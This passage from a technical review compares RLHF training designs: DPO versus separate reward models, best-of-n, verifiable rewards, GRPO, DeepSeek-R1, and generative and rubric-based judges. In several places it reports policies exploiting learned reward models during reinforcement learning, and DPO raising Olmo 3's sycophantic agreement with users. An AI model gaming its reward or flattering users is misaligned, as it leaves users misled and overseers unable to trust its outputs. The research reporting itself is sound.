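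DPO does not preserve the separation between goal and behavior that Leike and colleagues wanted. Nobody can inspect the reward to tell a bad goal from a failure to pursue a good one, because every policy, however badly trained, is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. That reward is β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], where π is the trained policy and ρ is the reference policy. The penalty for departing from ρ has the same formula, so the reward minus the penalty is zero for every response, and no other policy can achieve a higher average.

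DPO also changes how people correct mistakes in the reward. With a separate reward model, they can add comparisons, retrain the model and check its new scores before changing the policy. With DPO, they can still compare the policy's latest responses, but they can correct the reward only by changing the policy.

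## Tests of training with and without a separate reward model

DPO gives up some of what a separate reward model offers, but in practice this matters only if it produces worse policies. The fairest test is to train one policy through a reward model and another directly, using the same comparisons and the same starting model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, after proving that the two policies would be identical under ideal conditions.

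### Why the reward model shouldn't matter

The proof relies on the fact that every policy also defines a score for each response, which is the log of the probability that the policy writes it. In the simplest version there is no reference policy, and RLHF gives the policy a bonus for keeping its responses varied. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive, so that any set of scores one of them can represent, the other can too.
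2. Both methods look for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. They search the same options with the same goal, so they find the same scores.
3. The direct method is now finished. It has found a policy π whose scores are log π(y|x).
4. RLHF still has to find the best policy for those scores. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(score), and exp(log π(y|x)) is just π(y|x). Reinforcement learning therefore leads back to π.

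With a reference policy, RLHF and DPO match by the same reasoning, as long as the policy network can also represent the ideal solutions. Both versions of the argument assume that training finds the exact optimum.

Swamy and colleagues also argue that fitting a reward model can only lose information. The reward model learns what people prefer from the same comparisons that DPO uses. It can score any number of new responses from the policy, but no person has judged those responses, so the scores add no information about what people want.

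### The same comparisons, used in two ways

To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. They had about 93,000 human comparisons. They started the reward model from the same trained network as the policy and added one layer that outputs a score.

Both methods used the DPO loss, because comparing DPO with PPO would also have tested the difference between the two algorithms. In offline DPO, the policy trained on the human comparisons. In online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a pair. The policy generated all the summaries in one batch before training, so this was less "online" than the reinforcement learning in RLHF. All other settings were the same.

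A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the results below, which show how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person, across three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | Not reported |
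| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons. For the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO added nearly 10 points, while a second pass through the human data added only 2.5.

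GPT-4o judged 600 posts, so a single run's win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, but a similar gap at both sizes is unlikely to be due to chance. To check whether the policies had only learned to score well with GPT-4o, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well each policy met the original training objective, which combines fitting the human comparisons with staying near the reference policy. A round of online DPO improved an offline DPO policy on this measure too.

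### Explanations that fall short

At least one of the proof's assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before settling on a sixth.

A policy may learn more from its own responses. They reply that the reward model's labels on those responses add no information, and that one could in principle calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because training may not extract all the information in the comparisons.

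They also tested whether redundant samples might make training easier, as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Adding more of the policy's own samples therefore did little, but this doesn't show that the policy could have managed without any.

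Another possibility is that DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But both of their methods used the same form of penalty, and in earlier work by others, adding a more direct penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap.

The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, and reward models might also make better use of such varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which the starting model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still raised the win rate of an offline DPO policy from 56.8% to 65.2%.

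The results supported the fifth explanation, that separate reward models generalize better. This agrees with the results of Lin and colleagues and of Razin and colleagues on ranking unfamiliar responses. But the separate model was also better on new comparisons from the same dataset, so unfamiliar data can't be the whole reason for its advantage. At the smaller size, it gave people's actual choices a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward and 0.5 for guessing.

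Part of this difference comes from the reference policy. When Swamy and colleagues removed it from the implicit reward, the likelihood rose to 0.567, closing more than half of the gap. At the larger size, it rose from 0.545 to 0.598, close to the separate model's 0.610. They changed the scale of the scores at the same time, which also affects the likelihood, so the split is approximate.

### Is a judge simpler to learn than a writer?

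Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that judging summaries well requires a simpler function than writing good ones. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, but training usually needs less data to find simple ones. If the rule for judging a summary is simple, the reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train a model to write summaries, which takes more computing but no more human judgments.

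In their maze example, a reward model learning what counts as a good path needs only some examples in which people prefer paths that reach the exit without going through a wall. A model learning the policy directly needs examples that show which way to turn at every point in the maze.

On this view, DPO can't use the shortcut, because learning to judge with an implicit reward means learning to write. This claim is about how much data a network needs, whereas the 2018 researchers assumed that people would find judging easier than doing.

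Several results fit this explanation. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote several summaries and a reward model picked the best, a much smaller reward model picked about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. A larger reward model didn't improve results for a 1.4-billion-parameter summary model either.

The explanation also predicts that the reward model's advantage will disappear on tasks where judging an output is no simpler than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction on two such tasks.

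One test used two-word summaries, which are so short that writing them is hardly more complicated than judging them. GPT-4o wrote and compared the summaries used for training. Offline DPO won 21.9% of the time, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%.

**Matching a hidden summary.** This test used ROUGE-L as the true score, which measures how much of a hidden human-written summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A perfect reward model would have to encode the hidden summary for every post, and a model with that information could output the summaries directly. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still some room to improve.

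Both results match the prediction, but both also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them and fresh samples help the policy less. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries for new posts, so it may have scored summaries of those posts inaccurately.

The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, since enough data would teach even the writer directly. In the 2025 version of the paper, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the researchers trained on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to close the gap. The later version omits this test, and its main results show a gap of only about 6 points.

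Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They replaced the labels in a comparison dataset with random ones, then trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy on it, both starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter network. After three passes through the data, the DPO policy had memorized the random labels almost perfectly, while the reward model still predicted them no better than chance.

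The reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the policy's has about 103 million. The policy's extra parameters let DPO fit mistakes in the labels as well as real preferences. This supports the idea that a reward model learns a simpler function, although this is partly due to the network's design and not only the task.

### When DPO should win

A simple reward model is useful only if it can represent what people care about. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when it can't. They assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so their results depend only on what the networks can represent. In the table, a reward model is adequate if it can represent people's true preferences, and a policy is adequate if it can represent the ideal policy for those preferences.

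| | Adequate reward model | Inadequate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate policy** | Both methods reach the ideal policy | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **Inadequate policy** | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either method can win |

Suppose people care about accuracy but the reward model can only detect length. RLHF will then train the policy to write answers of a certain length, however many comparisons people provide. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so a capable enough policy can still learn to be accurate.

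When the policy is limited but the reward model isn't, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO uses the network's limited capacity to fit the comparisons, which isn't quite the same as writing the best responses. Shi and colleagues also found a case where a form of online DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with fresh comparisons from the true judge.

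If the reward model and the policy are both inadequate but equally expressive, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well. Online DPO can then beat both without a reward model, because it uses new, true comparisons of the policy's own responses.

Shi and colleagues think that when the policy and reward model are the same size, the policy is more often the inadequate one. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a DPO policy has to adjust the probability of each token according to how good the finished response is likely to be. How good it is likely to be depends on how the reference policy would continue. But developers have sometimes used reward models much smaller than their policies. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, and its reward model had 6 billion.

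Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, tested the theory using an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. The policy was limited by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its last few layers. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was limited, but lost when only the reward model was limited. RLHF also lost when both were limited, probably because the reward model was too weak. These are small experiments on old models, but they show that a separate reward model can make the policy worse.

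### How many comparisons each method needs

Even if both networks are adequate, they may need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues studied a simple task in which a response has two tokens and a reward model could use d features of the response, but only k of them matter for the first token. With n comparisons, the average squared error in DPO's implicit reward is of the order

d / n

while a reward model that looks for a small set of relevant features can reduce its error to the order of

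k × log d / n

DPO can't make the same saving because its policy also has to account for how the response will continue. That depends on the many features that affect the reference policy's choices, so DPO has to learn a complex function even when the reward is simple.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, 50 of them matter, and people provide a million comparisons. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is 0.001 and the reward model's is about 0.00035, roughly a third as large. It is realistic for only 5% of features to matter, since Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used 4.2–7.5% of them.

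However, finding the best small set of features can take an impractical amount of computing. For a more practical method, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most on the order of √(k × log d / n). In this example that is about 0.019, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The method may do better than this bound, but the proof doesn't establish that it beats DPO here.

Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which response was better or safer. The separate reward models learned more from the same data, especially when there were fewer comparisons.

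### Most experiments change two things at once

Swamy and colleagues' version of online DPO differs from offline DPO in two ways. A separate reward model scores the responses, and the policy trains on responses it generated. The 6-point gap combines the effects of both changes, so we can't tell from it how much the reward model contributed.

Earlier comparisons had the same problem. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the IPO loss on four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies trained on the original dataset, while the online policies trained on their own responses, as compared by a learned preference model. The online policies generally did better than offline policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, and their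 best results were also higher. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness, and making the policies larger didn't remove it.

Tang and colleagues mainly credited training on the policy's own responses. Offline training improved when they used data similar to what the starting model would write. They also found that offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two responses was preferred, but wrote worse responses. This counts against the view that a policy improves mainly by becoming a more accurate judge. It doesn't rule out a benefit from a separate judge, because every online policy in the main comparison was trained with one.

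In another 2024 study, Hamish Ivison and colleagues ranked the parts of preference training by how much they helped. Better preference data helped most, followed by using PPO instead of DPO, a better reward model, and then extra prompts. But here too, PPO combines a reward model with fresh samples, so either or both could explain its lead over DPO.

### Fresh samples with direct labels

Training a policy on fresh samples without a separate reward model can help separate the effects of the two. Shangmin Guo and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024. The policy generates new responses, a language model selects the better one, and DPO trains the policy directly on that choice. If this works as well as online training with a reward model, the fresh samples account for most of the benefit.

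Swamy and colleagues' experiment with the narrow dataset comes close to this test. The starting model wrote two summaries of each post, GPT-4o chose one, and they trained the policy on those choices with DPO. This gave a win rate of 56.8%, about the same as the 56.1% from human comparisons and a reward model. When they trained a reward model on GPT-4o's choices and used it to rank 25 new summaries per post from the starting model, the win rate was 58.8%. The reward model added at most 2 points, because some of the gain may have come from choosing among 25 summaries instead of two.

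The similar win rates don't prove that fresh samples can replace a reward model, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the final summaries. A policy trained on the judge's preferences has an advantage over one trained on human comparisons.

The reward model was more useful in the next round, when it ranked summaries from the improved policy and raised the win rate to 65.2%. GPT-4o could also have labeled those summaries directly. Swamy and colleagues don't report how that would have compared, which would have shown whether the improvement needed a reward model.

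### Changing one thing at a time

Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating the two causes. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations. In place of people, they used a larger reward model to label the original comparisons and judge the results. A second reward model, which helped to train the policy, had the same size and starting point as the policy and learned only from those comparisons.

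Each of their four main results below is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Source of the labels | Original responses | New responses from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Separate reward model | 68.0% | 72.7% |

The top left result is ordinary DPO. In the top right, the policy generated new responses in three rounds, and the best and worst were selected using an implicit reward. In the bottom left, training used a separate reward model's estimate of how likely each response was to win, but no new responses from the policy. The bottom right combines a separate reward model with new responses.

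In this test, using a separate reward model helped slightly more than using new responses. The reward model added 4.7 points with the original responses and 5.9 with new ones. New responses added 3.5 points without a separate reward model and 4.7 with one.

The separate reward model's gain on the original responses may also come from its softer labels. Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that A beat B, while the reward model might give a probability of 0.6 for a close call and 0.95 for an obvious one. Such labels may help regardless of which model produces them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking the probabilities from an implicit reward instead, and the policy did worse, so the choice of model mattered too. However, the final judge was itself a reward model, which may have made its preferences easier for another reward model to learn.

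The benefit on the original responses was smaller with larger policies. On an instruction-following test, adding the separate model's probabilities raised the length-adjusted score from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using a small language model as the judge instead of a trained reward model, with another language model defining the true preferences. The small judge matched those preferences only 52% of the time, compared with 82% for the reward model. The policy trained with the small judge had a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the one trained with the reward model. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' success with direct scoring, because their reward model had learned from the judge's own labels, while Zhang and colleagues' reward model had learned from better labels than the small judge could give.

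The benefits of a reward model and fresh samples also depend on the quality of the comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, the policy trained with both still had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. When they reversed 45%, ordinary DPO won 37.6% of the time, but the policy trained with both won only 11.3%, and it got worse with each round. A policy trained on the original responses using the separate model's probabilities still won 39.9%. The poor reward model greatly reduced the win rate only when the policy trained on new responses that the reward model had chosen.

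## Optimizing a policy against a score, with or without human judgment

Policy optimization is the remaining part of the 2017 recipe. Researchers can see how much it contributes by removing either reinforcement learning or the human judgments and keeping the other.

### Choosing among samples

The simplest substitute for reinforcement learning is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model only to choose among its responses. Using this method takes a lot of compute, because best-of-64 requires the policy to generate 64 responses for each one shown.

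Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-n on Reddit summaries, with n as high as 2,048. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers found the summaries about equally good. However, reinforcement learning had shifted the distribution of responses further, as measured by KL divergence. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 when n is 64.

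Best-of-n can even outperform reinforcement learning. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) first trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser by imitating people. People preferred the best of 64 answers from this model, as scored by a reward model, to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a version trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model to those ordinary answers only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. One possible reason is that 64 attempts can visit many more websites. Another is that the reward model had learned mostly from imitation and best-of-n answers, so reinforcement learning may have exploited its errors more easily.

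Developers can also optimize the policy by training it to imitate the winning samples. In this method, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, a reward model first picks the best of several responses to each prompt. (Nakano and colleagues use the same name for best-of-n.) The policy then trains on the winners and learns nothing directly from the other responses.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods using 10,000 human comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The figures are the rates at which people preferred each method's responses to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

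| Method | Use of the comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 44.3% |
| Imitating preferred responses | No reward model | 37.9% |
| Rejection sampling | Imitates the reward model's choices | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 | Shows the reward model's choice | 50.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Trains against the reward model | 55.1% |

Best-of-n achieved about three fifths of PPO's improvement. The standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points, so chance may explain part of the gap between them. Length may also explain part of the improvement over the starting model, because the judges tended to prefer longer responses and even best-of-16 doubled the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

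A reward model can therefore be useful without reinforcement learning, at least when the starting model already writes good responses some of the time. If the starting model writes a good response only once in a million attempts, a best-of-1,024 sample will include one about 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reach good responses in stages, because each improvement changes what the policy produces next. The Atari agents of 2017 started with random play, so choosing among their early attempts would have achieved very little.

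### FeedME: imitating what people rated highly

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations and top-rated outputs, a method it called FeedME, which used neither reinforcement learning nor a reward model. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and PPO.

Scale, which supplied human feedback to OpenAI, compared the two models in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* One task was to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the FeedME model was right 91.6% of the time and the RLHF model 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the FeedME model's. The RLHF model was also much better at writing rhyming poems, though its outputs were about 65% longer. The models may have differed in their training data too, so this is only a rough test of the methods.

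The second row of the table above is an adaptation of FeedME by Dubois and colleagues, and it made the model worse. It is a harsh test of the original, because the better of two responses may still be poor, whereas OpenAI kept only outputs with the top rating. Dubois and colleagues suggest that learning a reward model may be important, but in their own results DPO tied with PPO when a simulated judge replaced people. DPO learns from the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, and this may matter more than having a separate reward model.

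### Replacing the judge with a check

The opposite test keeps reinforcement learning and removes both the comparisons and the learned reward. A verifiable reward is a score from a fixed check, such as whether an answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), of which Lambert is the first author, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though earlier work had used the same idea for math. It works as follows:

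1. The researchers collect prompts with outcomes that a program can check. They used about 15,000 math problems with known answers and 15,000 instructions with a testable constraint, such as a word limit.
2. The policy writes a response. For a math problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For an instruction, a function tests whether the response meets the constraint.
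3. The response earns 10 points if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. PPO trains the policy to earn more points, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy.

The quantity to maximize is

v(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

which is the RLHF objective with the check v in place of the reward model r. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training raised the score on the GSM8K math problems from 84.3% to 87.6%, and on a test of following constraints from 81.1% to 82.4%. The average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

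Preference training still played a part. The starting model had already gone through DPO, and PPO worked best when its value function started as a copy of a reward model. But adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results worse and noisier. Over-optimization also occurred with an exact check, as average scores on the other tests dropped when the policy moved too far from its starting point.

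### Turning four scores into an update

PPO uses its value function to estimate how well the policy was likely to do, so that it can tell whether a response did better or worse than expected. This usually requires another network about as large as the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheaper alternative, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each response's reward r with the group's average. The result is called the advantage:

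advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers a math problem four times and the answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last responses more likely and the middle two less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes in a response that reaches the correct answer.

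If only the first answer were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others would get −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

To calculate the update, GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its probability when the policy generated it. It also caps the benefit of changing this ratio. With a cap of 20%, for instance, making a correct response more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain before new samples are drawn. A separate penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy.

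GRPO needs only a number for each response, and that number can come from any source. In *DeepSeekMath*, it came from a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* presents comparing responses within a group as a good match for reward models, because they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

### DeepSeek-R1, with and without a reward model

DeepSeek then used GRPO with rules in place of the reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers trained R1-Zero this way, starting from a language model that had no training on demonstrations or preferences. For math, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one. For programming, software ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

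On the 2024 AIME, a high school math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without being shown how, it learned to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

The researchers avoided neural reward models on these tasks because they had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward model to prevent this takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. A fixed answer key also lets the policy move much further from its starting point. The researchers set the coefficient on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy to only 0.001, and they replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The responses would have become less and less like a learned reward model's training data, but this change did not affect the answer key's accuracy.

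For the finished model, R1, the researchers did use reward models on general requests:

- **Helpfulness:** This reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, which assessed each pair four times with the responses in random order.
- **Safety:** This one learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons.

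DeepSeek used these reward models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because the policy learned to exploit them when they were used for longer. During that stage, the length-adjusted score on an instruction-following test rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. R1-Zero had scored 24.7% on the same instruction-following test. Other training contributed to the difference, but learning to solve math problems clearly hadn't been enough to make a good general assistant.

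### How far verifiable rewards reach

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training on text. Researchers still disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If training raises pass@1 to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, even though it could already find the answer. Reinforcement learning has then done roughly what best-of-100 with a perfect judge would do, while generating only one response.

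*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which standard RLVR often followed this pattern and sometimes lowered pass@k for large k. One reason is that groups in which every answer is wrong provide no signal, so the questions that most require new ways of reasoning provide none. The paper argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond this limit. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that hard problems do the most to widen the range of problems a model can solve, even though they add little to its overall score. This would explain why long training runs can expand that range on unfamiliar tasks.

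There is also evidence that some of the gain is easy to get without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which starting the untrained model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", recovered much of the benefit. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes part of its success to the starting model, which had seen a lot of math and code and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

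*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the prompts and the source of the reward independently. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved math and code nearly as much as RLVR on math did. But improvement on open-ended tasks, which have no correct answer, required a reward model. With a verifier, it leveled off whatever the prompts were. The result held for several model families and sizes, but only for single responses from models not using an extended reasoning mode.

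### Does this descend from the bet?

The best argument that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) belongs to the reward-modeling bet comes from the 2018 assumption that judging is easier than doing. A program can check a final answer almost instantly, even if finding it took thousands of words of reasoning. Leike and colleagues gave a very similar example, in which checking a round trip through every city is easier than finding one. RLVR also took many of its methods from reward modeling. *Tulu 3* uses the RLHF objective with one term replaced, and DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward.

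Reinforcement learning on a given score is older than the reward-modeling bet. Agents had learned to play Atari games from the game's score before Christiano and colleagues trained agents without access to it. Stiennon and colleagues list earlier work that used reinforcement learning to improve language systems' scores on fixed metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. Lambert distinguishes classical reinforcement learning, where the reward function is known, from RLHF, where it is learned from preferences. By that distinction, RLVR is classical reinforcement learning applied to a language model.

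The second argument is stronger, because the bet was on a way to get a reliable score from people's judgments when nobody can write the reward down. RLVR shares an assumption and some equations with that bet but doesn't test it. Its success shows how much policy optimization can achieve with a reliable score.

The original problem soon returned with R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct answers and formatting. It learned to give correct answers, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The researchers then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The added reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable text.

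That preference was simple enough to turn into a formula, but good writing is not, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) addresses this difficulty by learning a reward that recognizes expert writing. It also warns that non-experts' judgments can't certify expert quality, so the result still depends on who supplies the examples.

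## Which parts complete training recipes keep

The experiments described so far mostly changed one part of the 2017 recipe at a time, but developers of finished models combine methods. A single model may learn from demonstrations, comparisons, written criteria and answer keys.

InstructGPT is a useful baseline because its recipe was simple. Ouyang and colleagues started with imitation, then used all three parts of the 2017 recipe. No program checked whether an answer was correct.

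### Preference training next to answer keys

The research institute Ai2 trains its open models in three stages, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes as imitation, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The DPO stage uses comparisons made without human judges. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Ai2 made 125,000 of the pairs by taking one response from a language model with 32 billion parameters and another from a model with 0.6 billion, then labeling the larger model's response as better without judging either one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

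Even these cheap comparisons were useful. Ai2 ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model, starting either from imitation alone or from imitation followed by DPO. Starting after DPO gave the best overall results. On tests where reinforcement learning didn't raise scores, such as the chat test AlpacaEval, the model trained with DPO often started ahead and stayed ahead.

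DPO also more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically went along with users, and later training on verifiable rewards didn't undo the increase. Training only on the pairs from a large and a small model gave a higher rate than training only on the pairs that GPT had judged. No person judged either set, so human raters' liking for flattery can't be the direct cause.

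Other developers use preference training at a different stage. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chip company Nvidia trained first with verifiable rewards on many kinds of task at once, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. Six months later, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it ran verifiable-reward training and RLHF together, sending each response to either a checking program or a reward model depending on the task.

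The stages can interfere with each other. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's researchers tried running RLHF on responses both with and without reasoning first. The model's chat scores rose slightly, but it became so much worse at following instructions that it could not fully regain what it had learned from verifiable rewards. They then used RLHF only on responses with reasoning.

### Reward models that write out their judgments

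The reward models of 2017 to 2022 took an output and returned a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score or names a winner. In his 2024 Interconnects post, Lambert expected such models to match or surpass the older kind, although he worried about losing the fine gradations of a single numerical score.

Nvidia now prefers generative reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalized better than Bradley-Terry models, which makes them harder for a policy to exploit. Nvidia trained its own with reinforcement learning, using 128 prompts per update and eight written judgments for each prompt. The data included the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, votes from a website where people compare chatbots, and synthetic safety examples. The model received a higher reward when its judgments matched the recorded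 ones, so the human comparisons served as an answer key, much as correct answers do when other models learn to solve math problems.

The judge is also much larger than it used to be. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy. Nvidia built the judge for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter model, from a 235-billion-parameter Alibaba model.

A judge that writes before it answers is slow, so the number of judgments matters. Cascade 2 had its judge compare every pair of responses to a prompt, which for 16 responses would take 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia compared each response with one fixed response from Google's Gemma 4, which takes only 16 comparisons, and penalized the judge for long reasoning. The policy's reward then depends on how well it does against a fixed opponent, much like the reward in the derivation of IPO.

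These reward models still learn from human comparisons. "Generative" describes how a judge answers, not where its standards come from. The Chinese company Moonshot relies more on written standards. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined verifiable rewards with the model's critiques of its own responses. Nain (2025) explains in a summary of that work, also titled *Kimi K2*, that the critic starts from preference datasets, compares pairs of responses against written criteria, and keeps improving by learning from tasks with checkable answers.

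For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot used fixed rules on tasks with checkable solutions and generative reward models on general tasks. The reward models' criteria include helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail and the look of the model's documents and other artifacts. Moonshot also used these reward models on coding and search, in addition to the checks, with several sets of criteria so that the policy could not succeed by exploiting just one. People helped to prepare the demonstrations, but Moonshot doesn't say whether they judged anything for the reward models. *Kimi K3* (2026) again describes reinforcement learning on both general tasks and coding, and an independent reimplementation lists a generative reward model among its components.

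*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the separate reward model. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases where answers are easy to check. For everything else, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the policy can apply its own reasoning to new cases.

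This differs from the reward implicit in a DPO policy because DeepSeek's model writes its judgments in readable text and judges responses it has just written. But training that changes the policy also changes the judge, so the goal changes along with the behavior. The policy and the judge may also share weaknesses. If the model can't detect a certain kind of bad argument, it may write such arguments and then give them high scores.

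### Grading against a rubric

The written criteria in these recipes are called rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. The model sorts the criteria into essential points, important points, optional extras and common pitfalls, and weights each one. For a medical question, an essential criterion might be that the answer includes a safety warning, without which it is invalid.

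*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies the idea to research agents, which search for sources and write a report. A language model grades each report on every criterion, from 0 to 4, and the researchers divide the grade by 4 to get a score s between 0 and 1. With w as the weight of a criterion, the report's rubric score is

rubric score = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w)

The full reward also covers the report's format, its citations and the agent's use of search:

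reward = 0.5 × rubric score + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

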